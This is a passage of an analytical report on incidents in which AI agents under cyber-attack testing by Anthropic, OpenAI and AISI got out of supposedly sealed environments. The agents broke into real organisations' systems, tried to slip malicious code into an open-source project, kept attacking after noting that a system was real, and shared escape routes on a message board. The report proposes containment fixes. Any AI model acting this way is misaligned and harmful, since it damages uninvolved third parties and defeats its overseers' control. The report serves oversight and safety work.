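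Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The false instruction supports that view, but in all four Opus 4.7 runs, the attack continued even after the model had written in its reasoning that the system was real. Whether the failure was in operations or training matters for choosing a remedy but not for classifying the action, because breaking into a stranger's database is a failure and does the same damage in either case.

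The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

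AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 actions, adds that the task instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet.

### How the class should have changed

Each test had the right class for the facts its owner assumed, and those facts were wrong or out of date.

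| Tests | Assumption | When the class should have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The agents cannot reach the internet | Before the first run, since nobody had confirmed it |
| OpenAI | The agents cannot reach the internet or each other | In late May, when staff saw signs of both |
| AISI | Agents with internet access will attack only the simulated network | With the arrival of each more capable model |

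Until somebody has confirmed that a replica is sealed, Ghanem's rule for live systems should apply, with a person authorising each target. Nobody can do that for thousands of automated runs, so in practice the tests have to wait until the seal is confirmed. A program inside the test environment can check the seal cheaply by trying to reach outside addresses before each run and cancelling the run if any of them responds. If a break-in costs its victim $1 million, three victims in 141,006 runs amount to an expected loss of about $21 per run, so a check that costs $1 per run pays for itself if it prevents more than one in 21 break-ins.

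OpenAI had warning that its assumption was false. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were. They rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had internet access again. The rebuild closed the known routes but did not show that agents would fail to find others. A deliberate attempt to break out of the rebuilt environment would have tested whether other routes existed before the evaluations resumed.

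Isolation between the agents mattered as much as isolation from the internet, because the message board turned independent failures into a common-cause failure. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they cannot communicate, about one of them gets out on average. If they share what they find, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way out and all 1,200 can use it.

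AISI's case is different because its network worked as designed. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires a reason to grant access and is building finer controls. A list of permitted download sites would keep most of the benefit of internet access, since the agents needed it mainly to get tools. AISI also notes that nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. As with the deletion agent, though, a written instruction would be a weaker safeguard than restricted access.

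The failure rates in these tests varied widely with the setting. Anthropic found six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12. In AISI's tests, nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of bounds, compared with one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are uncertain because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left, so the runs were not independent.

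Tasks without a solution appear to have made the problem worse. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's tasks were also misconfigured, so that the agents' instructions made the intended route look impossible. However, agents also went out of bounds in some correctly configured runs. A failure rate measured on solvable tasks may therefore understate the rate on impossible ones, even when no attacker is involved. Testers can reduce this risk by checking that each task has a solution and by letting an agent report that it is stuck without losing credit.

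Slow detection increased the exposure. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company didn't find it until late July. AISI's agents began acting out of bounds on 25 July. A general security alarm revealed this on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that detecting such incidents afterwards will not be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Any such check will miss some attempts, so the network still has to be sealed.

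Anthropic and AISI both ran these tests to learn what models can do before their public release, so banning the tests would make this harder to learn. But the risk fell on people other than those who gained from the tests. A company that hires someone to attack its own live systems accepts the danger and can prepare by making backups and warning its staff. The organisations that the agents reached had not agreed to any risk, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them.
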